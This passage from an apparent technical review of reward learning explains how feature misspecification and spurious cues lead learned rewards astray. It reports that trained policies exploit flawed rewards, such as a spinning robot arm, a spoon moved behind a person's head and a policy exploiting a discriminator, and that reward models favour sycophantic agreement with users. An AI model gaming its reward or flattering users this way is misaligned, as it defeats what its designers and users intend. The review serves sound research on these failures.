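Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the robot to keep every ignored attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to change the proxy as the world changes. This isn't enough on its own, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain, and in the worst case the person does best to switch it off immediately. If the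 robot never wastes resources, the person can choose for the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource, and small steps will then be improvements. In the table, those attributes are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop.

Combining the two methods reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the attributes with the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the robot holds the others constant. These methods require the person to know the complete list of attributes, even though the robot doesn't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly an agent optimises, which is a blunter remedy.

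### How much missing information would explain the behaviour?

An analyst who has only recorded data can ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the behaviour to make sense. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning yields a reward that favours B and makes the doctors appear to be mistaken about one patient in four. A program that acted on this reward would give B to everyone.

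Benac and colleagues assume instead that the experts are nearly always right. Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour. It then freezes that reward and looks for small adjustments, different for each patient or episode, that make the remaining actions look optimal. The adjustments are bumps in the reward at certain places in the space of recorded observations, and the method penalises their total size. That size is the measure of how much information may be missing. (Without fixed bumps, the measure would be meaningless, because the program could halve the missing quantity and double its weight.)

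In simulated navigation tasks, the recorded data left out which way the agent was supposed to turn. The average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact decided a single turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts decided two turns. It therefore rose with the number of hidden facts rather than the number of turns they decided.

They also used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure:

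| Recorded information | Actions explained by one shared reward | After adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding uninformative variables barely changed the size, while adding informative ones more than halved it. The remaining 5.6 might reflect bedside observations that nobody recorded. It might equally reflect disagreement or error among doctors, since the method attributes all inconsistency to missing information.

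The measure can also miss an omission entirely. The person who always takes route C behaves consistently, and a liking for delay explains every trip, so no adjustment is needed even though the feature that matters is missing.

### Too few features or too many?

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested several kinds of wrong feature list in one simulated building. A designer sets the insulation and airflow of eight zones, and a controller with unknown priorities then heats and cools them. The designer infers those priorities from the controller's behaviour and uses them to improve the settings. The score is the designer's total reward, where a less negative number is better:

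| What the designer assumes about the controller | Designer's score |
|---|---|
| The correct features | −129.6 |
| No products of two zones' temperatures, though the controller cares about them | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| The three most important weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| Three weights that the data barely reveal fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two unnecessary features added | −131.8 |
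| Five unnecessary features added | −130.9 |
| No account taken of how the controller will respond | −153.2 |

Almost none of the changes to the feature list made much difference to the score. The biggest loss among the altered lists came from fixing weights at their *true* values, so the score can't be a simple measure of how accurate the inferred reward is. A designer who knew the true reward exactly did worse than one who inferred it. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the true reward in this building is so steep that it destabilises the search for good settings, while their inference method smooths it. The experiment never removed an important feature altogether, so it is evidence that this method tolerates some errors in the list, but little evidence about how much harm comes from leaving out a feature like metres near patients.

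The formulas for comparisons allow a more direct answer. Suppose the correlation between minutes and metres is 0.6, and the data give a standard error of 0.10 for the cost of a minute when metres are left out of the model. Including metres raises the standard error to about 0.125. If the person doesn't care about metres, this increase is the only harm from including them, and about 56% more data would make up for it. If the person does care, and the true cost is 1 for each feature, leaving metres out puts the estimated cost of a minute near 1.45, however much data there is.

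Ignoring the shrinkage, including a feature lowers the average squared error in the other feature's weight exactly when the included feature's true weight is larger than the standard error of its estimate. This threshold is 0.125 in this example and 0.32 with the old wing's correlation of 0.95. So a designer with little data, or with two features that nearly always move together, can be right to leave out a feature that matters slightly. As the amount of data grows, the threshold falls towards zero.

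This calculation applies to estimating a weight on data like those already collected, but an unnecessary feature can do more harm once an optimiser acts on the learned reward. Suppose the program gives such a feature a weight of 0.1 by chance. If the feature varied by only a unit or so in the data, the mistake goes unnoticed. But if the robot can raise the feature to 100, it gains 10 units of reward for something that doesn't matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar danger in a reward that gives slight credit to a stepping stone towards the real goal. An agent receives a large reward M each time it reaches the goal, but then has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. If the stepping stone pays only M/20 per step and the round trip to the goal takes more than 20 steps, the agent earns more by staying on the stepping stone forever.

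Unnecessary features also increase the amount of data needed, because the expected squared error is proportional to the number of features. A designer who lists 50 features when 5 would do needs ten times as much data for the same accuracy. The data can at least correct the weights of the 45 unnecessary features, provided that each varies separately.

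## How can a reward model predict preferences well and still reward the wrong behaviour?

A spurious feature predicts a person's choices in the data but is not something the person cares about. If it rarely changes without a matching change in what the person does care about, a reward model can rely on it and still predict nearly every new choice of the same kind. The mistake shows up when an optimiser finds behaviour that changes one without the other. This is reward misgeneralization, in which the learned reward agrees with the true one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

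Suppose the hospital wants the courier robot to stop as close as possible to a ward door. Let x be its position along the corridor in metres, with the door at 0, so the true reward is −|x|. In 95% of the recorded stops the robot is within the last metre before the door, and in the other 5% it has overshot by up to a metre. Stops are spread evenly within each group. Consider the reward r = x, under which further along is always better. It correctly ranks pairs in which both stops are before the door, which make up 90.25% of all pairs. In the 9.5% of pairs with one stop on each side, it ranks the overshoot higher, which is right half the time. It is wrong about the 0.25% of pairs in which both stops are past the door. The reward therefore agrees with the true reward on 95% of pairs, but a robot that maximises it drives past the door to the end of the corridor.

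### Accurate rewards, failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work on this problem. It used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

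Each task had a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on this reward, then made the policy act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced trajectories ranging from excellent to useless. They compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

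| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the networks predicted new comparisons about as well as the ones they had trained on. Poor optimisation doesn't explain them either. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on it. On the true reward, the two policies scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively.

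Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 substantially raised the success rate in only one of the three tasks. The rate rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

A simulated running task called Half Cheetah went better. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. With the largest data set, the learned reward correctly preferred the policy trained on the true reward. (The policy trained on the learned reward still ran badly, which in this case does point to the optimiser.)

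### What the networks had learned

The Feeding robot made the same mistake as the courier at the ward door. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's predicted the reward nearly as well as the distance between them. The network rewarded the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

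In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High joint speeds were slightly more common in recorded states with a high reward, so the network learned a small positive effect of speed on reward. The arm never spun nearly as fast in the recorded trajectories as it did under the trained policy, and at such speeds this small effect outweighed everything else. Yet the same network correctly gave lower scores to recorded trajectories in which the arm only folded than to those in which it reached the target.

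The Itch Scratching network put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch. The network also learned a signed difference where it needed an absolute one.

Tien and colleagues diagnosed these errors by computing the slope of the learned reward with respect to each input, meaning how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly, at every step of a trajectory. The slopes of a linear reward are its weights, which are the same in every state, while a network's slopes can vary between states. A correct reward for Feeding would have a slope that changes sign when the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned slope stayed nearly constant.

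Part of the linear analysis carries over to networks. A network can compute a distance from signed differences, which a weighted sum can't do whatever the data. The span of the inputs is therefore no longer the obstacle, but the data must still provide evidence that the distance is what matters. The variance calculation for correlated features explained why a test on more data of the same kind can miss a large error, and that reasoning doesn't require a linear reward. Optimisers also tend to find whatever the reward overestimates, whether or not the reward is linear. With a network, however, a designer no longer has the small matrix that shows which combinations of weights the data leave undetermined. A network's behaviour beyond its data is also harder to predict than that of a linear reward, which continues at the same slope.

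### Bad inputs or poor coverage?

To separate the causes, Tien and colleagues removed distractors, which are inputs that the true reward doesn't depend on. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance from the tip to the target and the size of the torques, but the network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing the distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the true reward depends on the signed difference. So the spinning came from an unnecessary input combined with data that never showed very fast spinning, while the spoon behind the head came from poor data coverage alone.

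Leaving out a necessary input did even more damage. When the Feeding network could not observe the food particles, the resulting policy succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when it could. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network had shifted weight to the position of the spoon, and also to a joint angle and two motor commands that had no bearing on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the particles. The robot therefore didn't need this information to feed someone, but the program needed it to learn that feeding was the aim. (The 97% is far above the 60% in the main comparison, so results on this task evidently vary a lot between set-ups.)

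Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target far enough from its previous point of contact and without too much force. The network received all the quantities needed to compute this, including those from the previous step. Learning still failed with more data, a larger network, correct labels and no distractors. Adding a single yes-or-no input, "scratched", drastically improved the policy. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network relies on a few variables that predict the reward throughout a trajectory and fails to learn a combination of many variables that matters only at certain moments. The choice of features can therefore make a large difference even when the network could, in principle, compute them from its other inputs.

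Noisy labels led to far worse policies, even though the reward models predicted new comparisons at least as accurately as those trained on perfect labels. The researchers simulated people who followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 instead of always choosing the better trajectory. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, because most pairs differed a lot. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

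A measure called EPIC, which compares two reward functions while ignoring potential shaping and overall scale, shows how this can happen. A distance of 0 means that the two are equivalent on the states considered:

| Learned reward | Distance from the true reward on training states | Distance on the states its policy visited |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
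| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The noisy labels and the larger network both moved the learned reward closer to the true one on the training states but further from it on the states the policy visited. Hiding the food instead raised the distance on the training states from 0.165 to 0.684, so that fault would have been visible before anyone trained a policy.

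Two attempted repairs failed. In the first, the researchers trained another network to distinguish the training states from those the policy visited, and penalised the policy for the difference. The policy exploited this network's errors too, and performance got worse. In the second, they collected comparisons of the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds of ten trajectories each. The reward model's accuracy stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because such comparisons should cover exactly the states where the reward is wrong. However, the researchers call this test preliminary, and they retrained the reward and the policy only briefly in each round.

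### Data that separate the cues

Choosing questions more carefully may work better. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks, each with a known spurious cue. In three, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, although the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of training episodes but not in the tests.

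Their method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It selects the new trajectory whose place in the list would reveal the most about the reward, then asks a person to compare that trajectory with others on the list until its place is known. Each placement implies a comparison with everything else on the list, so a few answers yield many comparisons. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method with the same number of questions. The standard deviation was 2.0, compared with 12.8 for the standard method, which sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the spurious one.

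The new method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, and every method did badly in the sixth. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. They also simulated people who made few mistakes. A wrong answer could do more damage here than in an ordinary data set, because it misranks a trajectory against several others at once.

Another approach is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies ties for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response as high-reward if the trained model makes it much more likely than the original model did. When each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant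 for each prompt, DPO reduces to the Bradley–Terry fit on feature differences.

To get exact formulas, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate when differences in reward are small. Take one real feature and one spurious feature. Suppose that, across randomly ordered pairs, the differences in each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Let R and S be the average amounts by which the preferred response exceeds the other on the real and the spurious feature. Up to a common factor, the learned weights are

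real weight = (R − ρS) / (1 − ρ²)

spurious weight = (S − ρR) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6 and R = 0.5, the spurious feature gets no weight if S is exactly 0.3, the value that its correlation with the real feature alone would produce. If S is 0.4, the weights are 0.41 for the real feature and 0.16 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature counts more than a third as much. More comparisons from the same source don't correct the error, because they don't change S or R. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight in this approximation is generally nonzero when the spurious feature has a nonzero average or correlates with a real one.

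Comparisons don't always mislead. If the features include everything people care about, and the earlier conditions for identifying weights from comparisons hold, the full logistic fit gives a spurious feature a weight of zero. The extra 0.1 in S needs some cause. For example, people might be swayed by the cue themselves, or respond to a missing feature that goes with it. A spurious feature can also keep some weight because training stops too soon. The first steps of training change the weights in proportion to R and S, so a spurious feature with a positive S gains weight at the start, even if longer training would remove that weight.

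Tie training labels one of the two equally good responses as the winner by tossing a coin. The ties contribute nothing to R or S on average, and they don't vary the real feature, but they do vary the spurious one. Any weight on it now makes the program confidently wrong about half of the ties. In the simple case where ρ is 0, adding ties multiplies the spurious weight by

(1 − t) / (1 − t + t·v)

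where t is the share of ties in the training data and v is the variance of their spurious differences, compared with 1 for the ordinary pairs. With t = 0.25 and v = 5, the spurious weight falls to 37.5% of its former size and the real weight doesn't change.

The benefit also appeared in neural networks, to which the formulas don't strictly apply. In a simulated task, Moya and colleagues trained a network on data with a spurious correlation and tested it with the correlation reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% however much ordinary data they used, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties. They then trained a language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating decided which hotel was better, while details such as the size of the lobby and the age of the building merely went along with quality in training:

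| Training data | Details go with quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details go against quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary comparisons and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both responses equally, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, rank ties by the gap between the two scores and keep those with the largest gaps. In a similar hotel task with the details reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the largest-gap ties and 59.3% with random ones.

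These experiments made ties by changing details that the researchers knew to be irrelevant. With real data, someone must judge whether two responses are equally good, and that judgement may be biased. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of these papers, gives the example of responses that look equally good after careful inspection. The person replying agrees that training on such ties can't take a model beyond what careful inspection reveals, but says it can still make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance.

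People can also say why they prefer something. In the old wing of the hospital, where slower trips also pass more patients, choosing one trip over another reveals little about which feature mattered. Adding "because it stays away from patients" identifies the feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turn each reason into a direction in the space where a network represents trajectories. Their program learns to score trajectories mainly along that direction and to give less weight to whatever is unrelated to it. A reason such as "avoids collisions" can apply to many tasks, so what the program learns in one can carry over to another. Its predictions of preferences were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when the spurious correlations changed, and its policies did up to twice as well on new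 tasks. The method relies on people giving their real reasons, and they won't mention a cue that sways them unconsciously.

### Length, agreement and other cues in language models

Spurious cues are a persistent problem in reward models for language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four of the best available reward models and an older one for biases, and tried to remove each bias without retraining.

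Their method brings the problem back to linear rewards. The last step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum, w·h, where h is a long list of numbers that the network has computed from the prompt and the response. To find the direction of a cue such as length, the researchers average h over long answers, subtract its average over short answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then replace h with

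h − (p·h)·p

which has no component along p. When the score is w·h, this has the same effect as replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)·p.

The test for length used school mathematics problems. Each had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 480. The older model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected. Removing one direction reduced both kinds of error.

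All five models also penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced how often the models chose it by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they preferred the one stated without doubt. Removing a direction for hedging reduced this bias. The models then tended to prefer the direct answer on questions they could judge correctly and the hedged answer on questions they couldn't.

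A related test measured whether the reward models favoured a statement of high confidence more when the answer was right. The strength of the correction mattered. In one model, removing the whole component raised the correlation between the preferred level of confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, removing the whole component lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the direction also carried useful information, while removing half left it at 0.35.

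The corrections slightly reduced average accuracy on a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3% at most. Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 responses to each prompt, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Response quality, measured with an adjustment for length, improved for four of the five reward models.

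Two other biases resisted this treatment. One was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user. The researchers selected questions that a reward model judged correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. This is probably because the network represents agreement with the user along much the same direction as information needed to judge the answer.

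The other was sensitivity to style. Each reward model gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings. Fein and colleagues expect a single linear correction to work poorly here, because style is mixed up with content and the effect varies with the prompt. The next section covers reward models built on interpretable internal features, a more thorough alternative.

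### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

A correction can also succeed on the data used to check it and fail in use. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested an earlier method that estimates how reward depends on length across a whole data set and subtracts the trend. On a set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length over all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed to work. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts all four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, the correlation within prompts was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction, the four newer ones more strongly than before.

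A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model has no preference about length among answers to the same question, but one question calls for longer answers and gets higher scores:

| Question | Words | Original reward | Reward minus 0.01 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 320 | 3 | −0.2 |

Across all four answers, the reward rises by about 0.01 per word, so the correction subtracts that amount for each word. This removes the overall trend, but the model now gives the shorter answer to each question a higher score. The difference between the two questions' scores did not come from a preference for length, and as the discussion of zero points showed, comparisons within prompts don't determine that difference.

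A correction that works within prompts can still shift the problem to another cue. If the designer deletes a feature and refits the reward, correlated features take over part of the deleted feature's weight, according to the formula for omitted features. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the problem can shift even when every other weight stays the same.

To see why, suppose a reward model favours both long and confident responses, with a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence. Let both features be normally distributed with variance 1 among the original language model's responses, with a correlation of ρ, and give the usual penalty on moving away from that model a strength of 1. The best policy then changes the averages by

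change in length = (weight on length) + ρ·(weight on confidence)

change in confidence = (weight on confidence) + ρ·(weight on length)

Hedging adds words, so longer responses may be less confident. If ρ is −0.5, the change in confidence is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the reward for length cancels the reward for confidence. If the designer removes the weight on length, average confidence rises by 0.5. The reward model was already biased towards confidence, but its bias towards length hid the effect.

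Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they trained a small language model with a strong reward model and added a penalty for length. The heaviest penalty they tried shortened the average response from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. They did four runs for each size of penalty, so this is good evidence about one language model and one reward model.

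A length penalty could also encourage a model to flatter users by agreeing with them. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a conflict in which other readers thought they were at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the training experiment found no significant change in flattery.

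Checking the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such shifts. If the original language model in the example above had ρ = 0, average confidence would rise by 0.5 both before and after the correction, so removing the weight on length would shift nothing. Yet the reward model, the correction and the test responses could all be the same as in the original example. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true reward, even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the set.

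They recommend using both the original and the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then comparing the quality of the resulting responses and any cues that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of this evidence. Twelve had evidence of better responses after optimisation, but not enough of the other cues were measured to establish that the bias had not moved to one of them.

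A designer can also correct several cues at once. The method of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, is called PRISM and changes the training objective in two ways. First, it replaces the usual loss for a comparison with

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂ − λK)

where σ is the logistic function, r₁ is the reward of the preferred response, r₂ is the reward of the other, and λ sets the strength of the change. K measures how similar the two responses are in the listed cues. For a single cue it is exp(−difference²/ω²), where ω sets how quickly similarity falls, and for several cues it is a weighted average of such terms. If two responses have the same length and tone, K is 1, and the program has to separate their rewards by more to reach the same loss. With λ = 1 and equal rewards, such a pair pulls on the weights 46% harder than a pair that differs greatly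 in the cues. Training therefore concentrates on choices that the cues can't explain.

The second change penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each cue across a batch of training examples. Because a batch contains many prompts, this penalty, like the length correction, may also discourage correlations that arise because some questions need longer answers. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data and made the policies trained on them less dependent on the cues. But PRISM can only act on cues that someone has listed and can measure. A designer who lists length and tone but not confidence could still end up with a language model that sounds surer and is more often wrong.

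## Can a learner notice inadequate features and acquire better ones?

A program can only weigh the features on its list. If no weighting makes a person's behaviour look sensible, the list may be inadequate. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turns this sign into a measurement by inferring the rationality parameter β along with the weights, whereas most methods fix β in advance. High values of β become probable if some weighting explains the person's input well. Otherwise, the person looks erratic under every weighting, and only low values fit.

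### When no weighting fits

Suppose a nurse sends the courier along route B ten times because B is the only route without heavy doors. The robot's features are minutes and metres near patients, and neither penalty can be negative. B is never the best route under such penalties. The noisy-choice model gives B a probability of one third when β is 0 and less for every higher β, so the ten trips make β = 0 the most likely value. At β = 0, all weightings predict the same behaviour, so the robot hardly changes its estimates of the two penalties. This is right, because the nurse's choice had nothing to do with either.

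The program keeps a probability for each pair of w and β, and updates it after each input:

new P(w, β) ∝ P(input | w, β) · old P(w, β)

The program only considers weight vectors of length 1, since doubling w and halving β would change no prediction. This makes the inferred β depend on the units of the features. A person with a = 2, b = 1 and β = 1 has a weight vector of length 2.24, so the program infers a β of 2.24. If the designer records closeness in tens of metres, the weights become 2 and 10, and the program infers a β of 10.2 for the same person. A designer who treats any β below 5 as a warning would get one only in the first case.

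Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the arm's speed and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table, the most probable combination of weights and β had the right weights and the highest β. A person's less precise demonstration of the same behavior also led to the right weights, but with a lower β. The next demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, and none of the three features measured that distance. After that demonstration, the probability was spread almost evenly over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β.

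A careless person also lowers β. At β = 0 the model gives every sequence of ten trips the same probability, so someone who picks routes at random looks much like the nurse who always avoids doors. This does little harm when the robot only has to decide how much to learn, since it should learn little about minutes and metres from either person. But it matters if the robot has to decide whether to ask for a new feature. The robot can't tell the two people apart from the value of β alone, but it can if it also looks at repetition. A person choosing at random would take B ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, so something must be driving the nurse's choice.

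The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If C were the route without doors, the nurse would take it every time, and the robot would infer a high β and a strong dislike of passing patients. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a program can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in this way, especially when its features can express many objectives. The error would become apparent only if the robot received more varied input that no single weighting could explain.

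Robots that learn from pushes have to judge each push quickly, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut. It compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β ≈ k / (2λ(‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

Here k is the number of joints the person can affect and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1, and the person's push has a squared size of 10. If a squared size of 9 would have been enough, β is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, β is 0.44, because most of the person's effort went into something the features don't measure.

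The program then scales its usual update of the weights by the probability that the listed features explain the push. The researchers related β to this probability using pushes from people they had told what to correct. In one example, the robot's only relevant feature was distance from the table, and a person kept pushing to hold a mug upright. With a fixed β, the robot attributed the pushes to distance from the table, and its path oscillated. With an estimated β, it changed the weight on that feature much less. Neither version learned to keep the mug upright, since neither had a feature for that.

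### A separate reliability for each feature

A single β assumes that a person is equally careful about everything. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup level and forget about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own reliability:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

Only the products βᵢwᵢ affect the prediction. If a product is close to zero, the person may not care about that feature (wᵢ is small) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ is small). The demonstrations can't distinguish these cases, so the program has to query the person.

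To decide what to ask about, the program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they are controlling it. What counts as steady differs between features, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators who pursued or ignored each one and recorded the typical variance in both cases. The program compares the real variances with these references and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Beforehand, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

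The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. When fitting the weights, the program gives the new demonstrations a high β for the named features and a low β for the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Variance is an imperfect guide to attention, because a feature that the setting holds almost constant will vary little whether or not anyone attends to it. The method also treats the variances of different features as independent, although features often vary together.

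A simulated robot arm carried a coffee cup across a table. Ten initial demonstrations neglected one of four relevant features, and up to five more targeted the feature the program selected. Selecting the feature by variance led to better rewards than selecting it at random in all four cases. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was already good at the start, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

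Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. They scored the learned reward by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test paths. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt.

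The gain depended on how the program used the demonstrations. If it gave all demonstrations and features the same β, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. If it assumed in all three conditions that people had focused on the right feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which feature people had focused on, and the program can reasonably assume this only after the robot has named the feature. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested communication but not the detection method.

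When the request named a feature, people controlled the other features less tightly, as intended, but they also differed more from one another on the named one. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation between participants was 0.022 after a plain request and 0.099 after one that named the feature. Some took the request to mean keeping a safe working distance, and others moved the arm as far away as they could. If a program pooled these demonstrations and applied the variance test again, the result might suggest that people had neglected the feature they were trying to teach.

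Demonstrating a neglected feature again requires more work from someone who already struggled to show it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, the robot asks for comparisons instead. It first sorts the features into well demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the weights of the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain. These mostly vary the neglected features, since most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

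Across 20 simulated set-ups, the edited beliefs led to rewards 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a set-up with two neglected features. When the program wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it threw away a good estimate and had to relearn it.

The robot can also tell people to focus on the neglected feature when they answer. In simulation this helped at first, but with one neglected feature the reward later got worse. If people attend only to distance from the laptop, the robot can't learn how much that distance matters compared with spilling the coffee. For that, it needs answers that depend on both features. The program also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so as the weight on distance from the laptop grew, the other weights had to shrink.

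Another 12 people answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited beliefs and with and without the instruction to focus. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The instruction also lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. These participants found answering questions much less physically demanding than the earlier study's participants found guiding the arm (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. This study didn't test detection either, because the initial demonstrations came from a simulated person and the program was given the correct sorting of the features.

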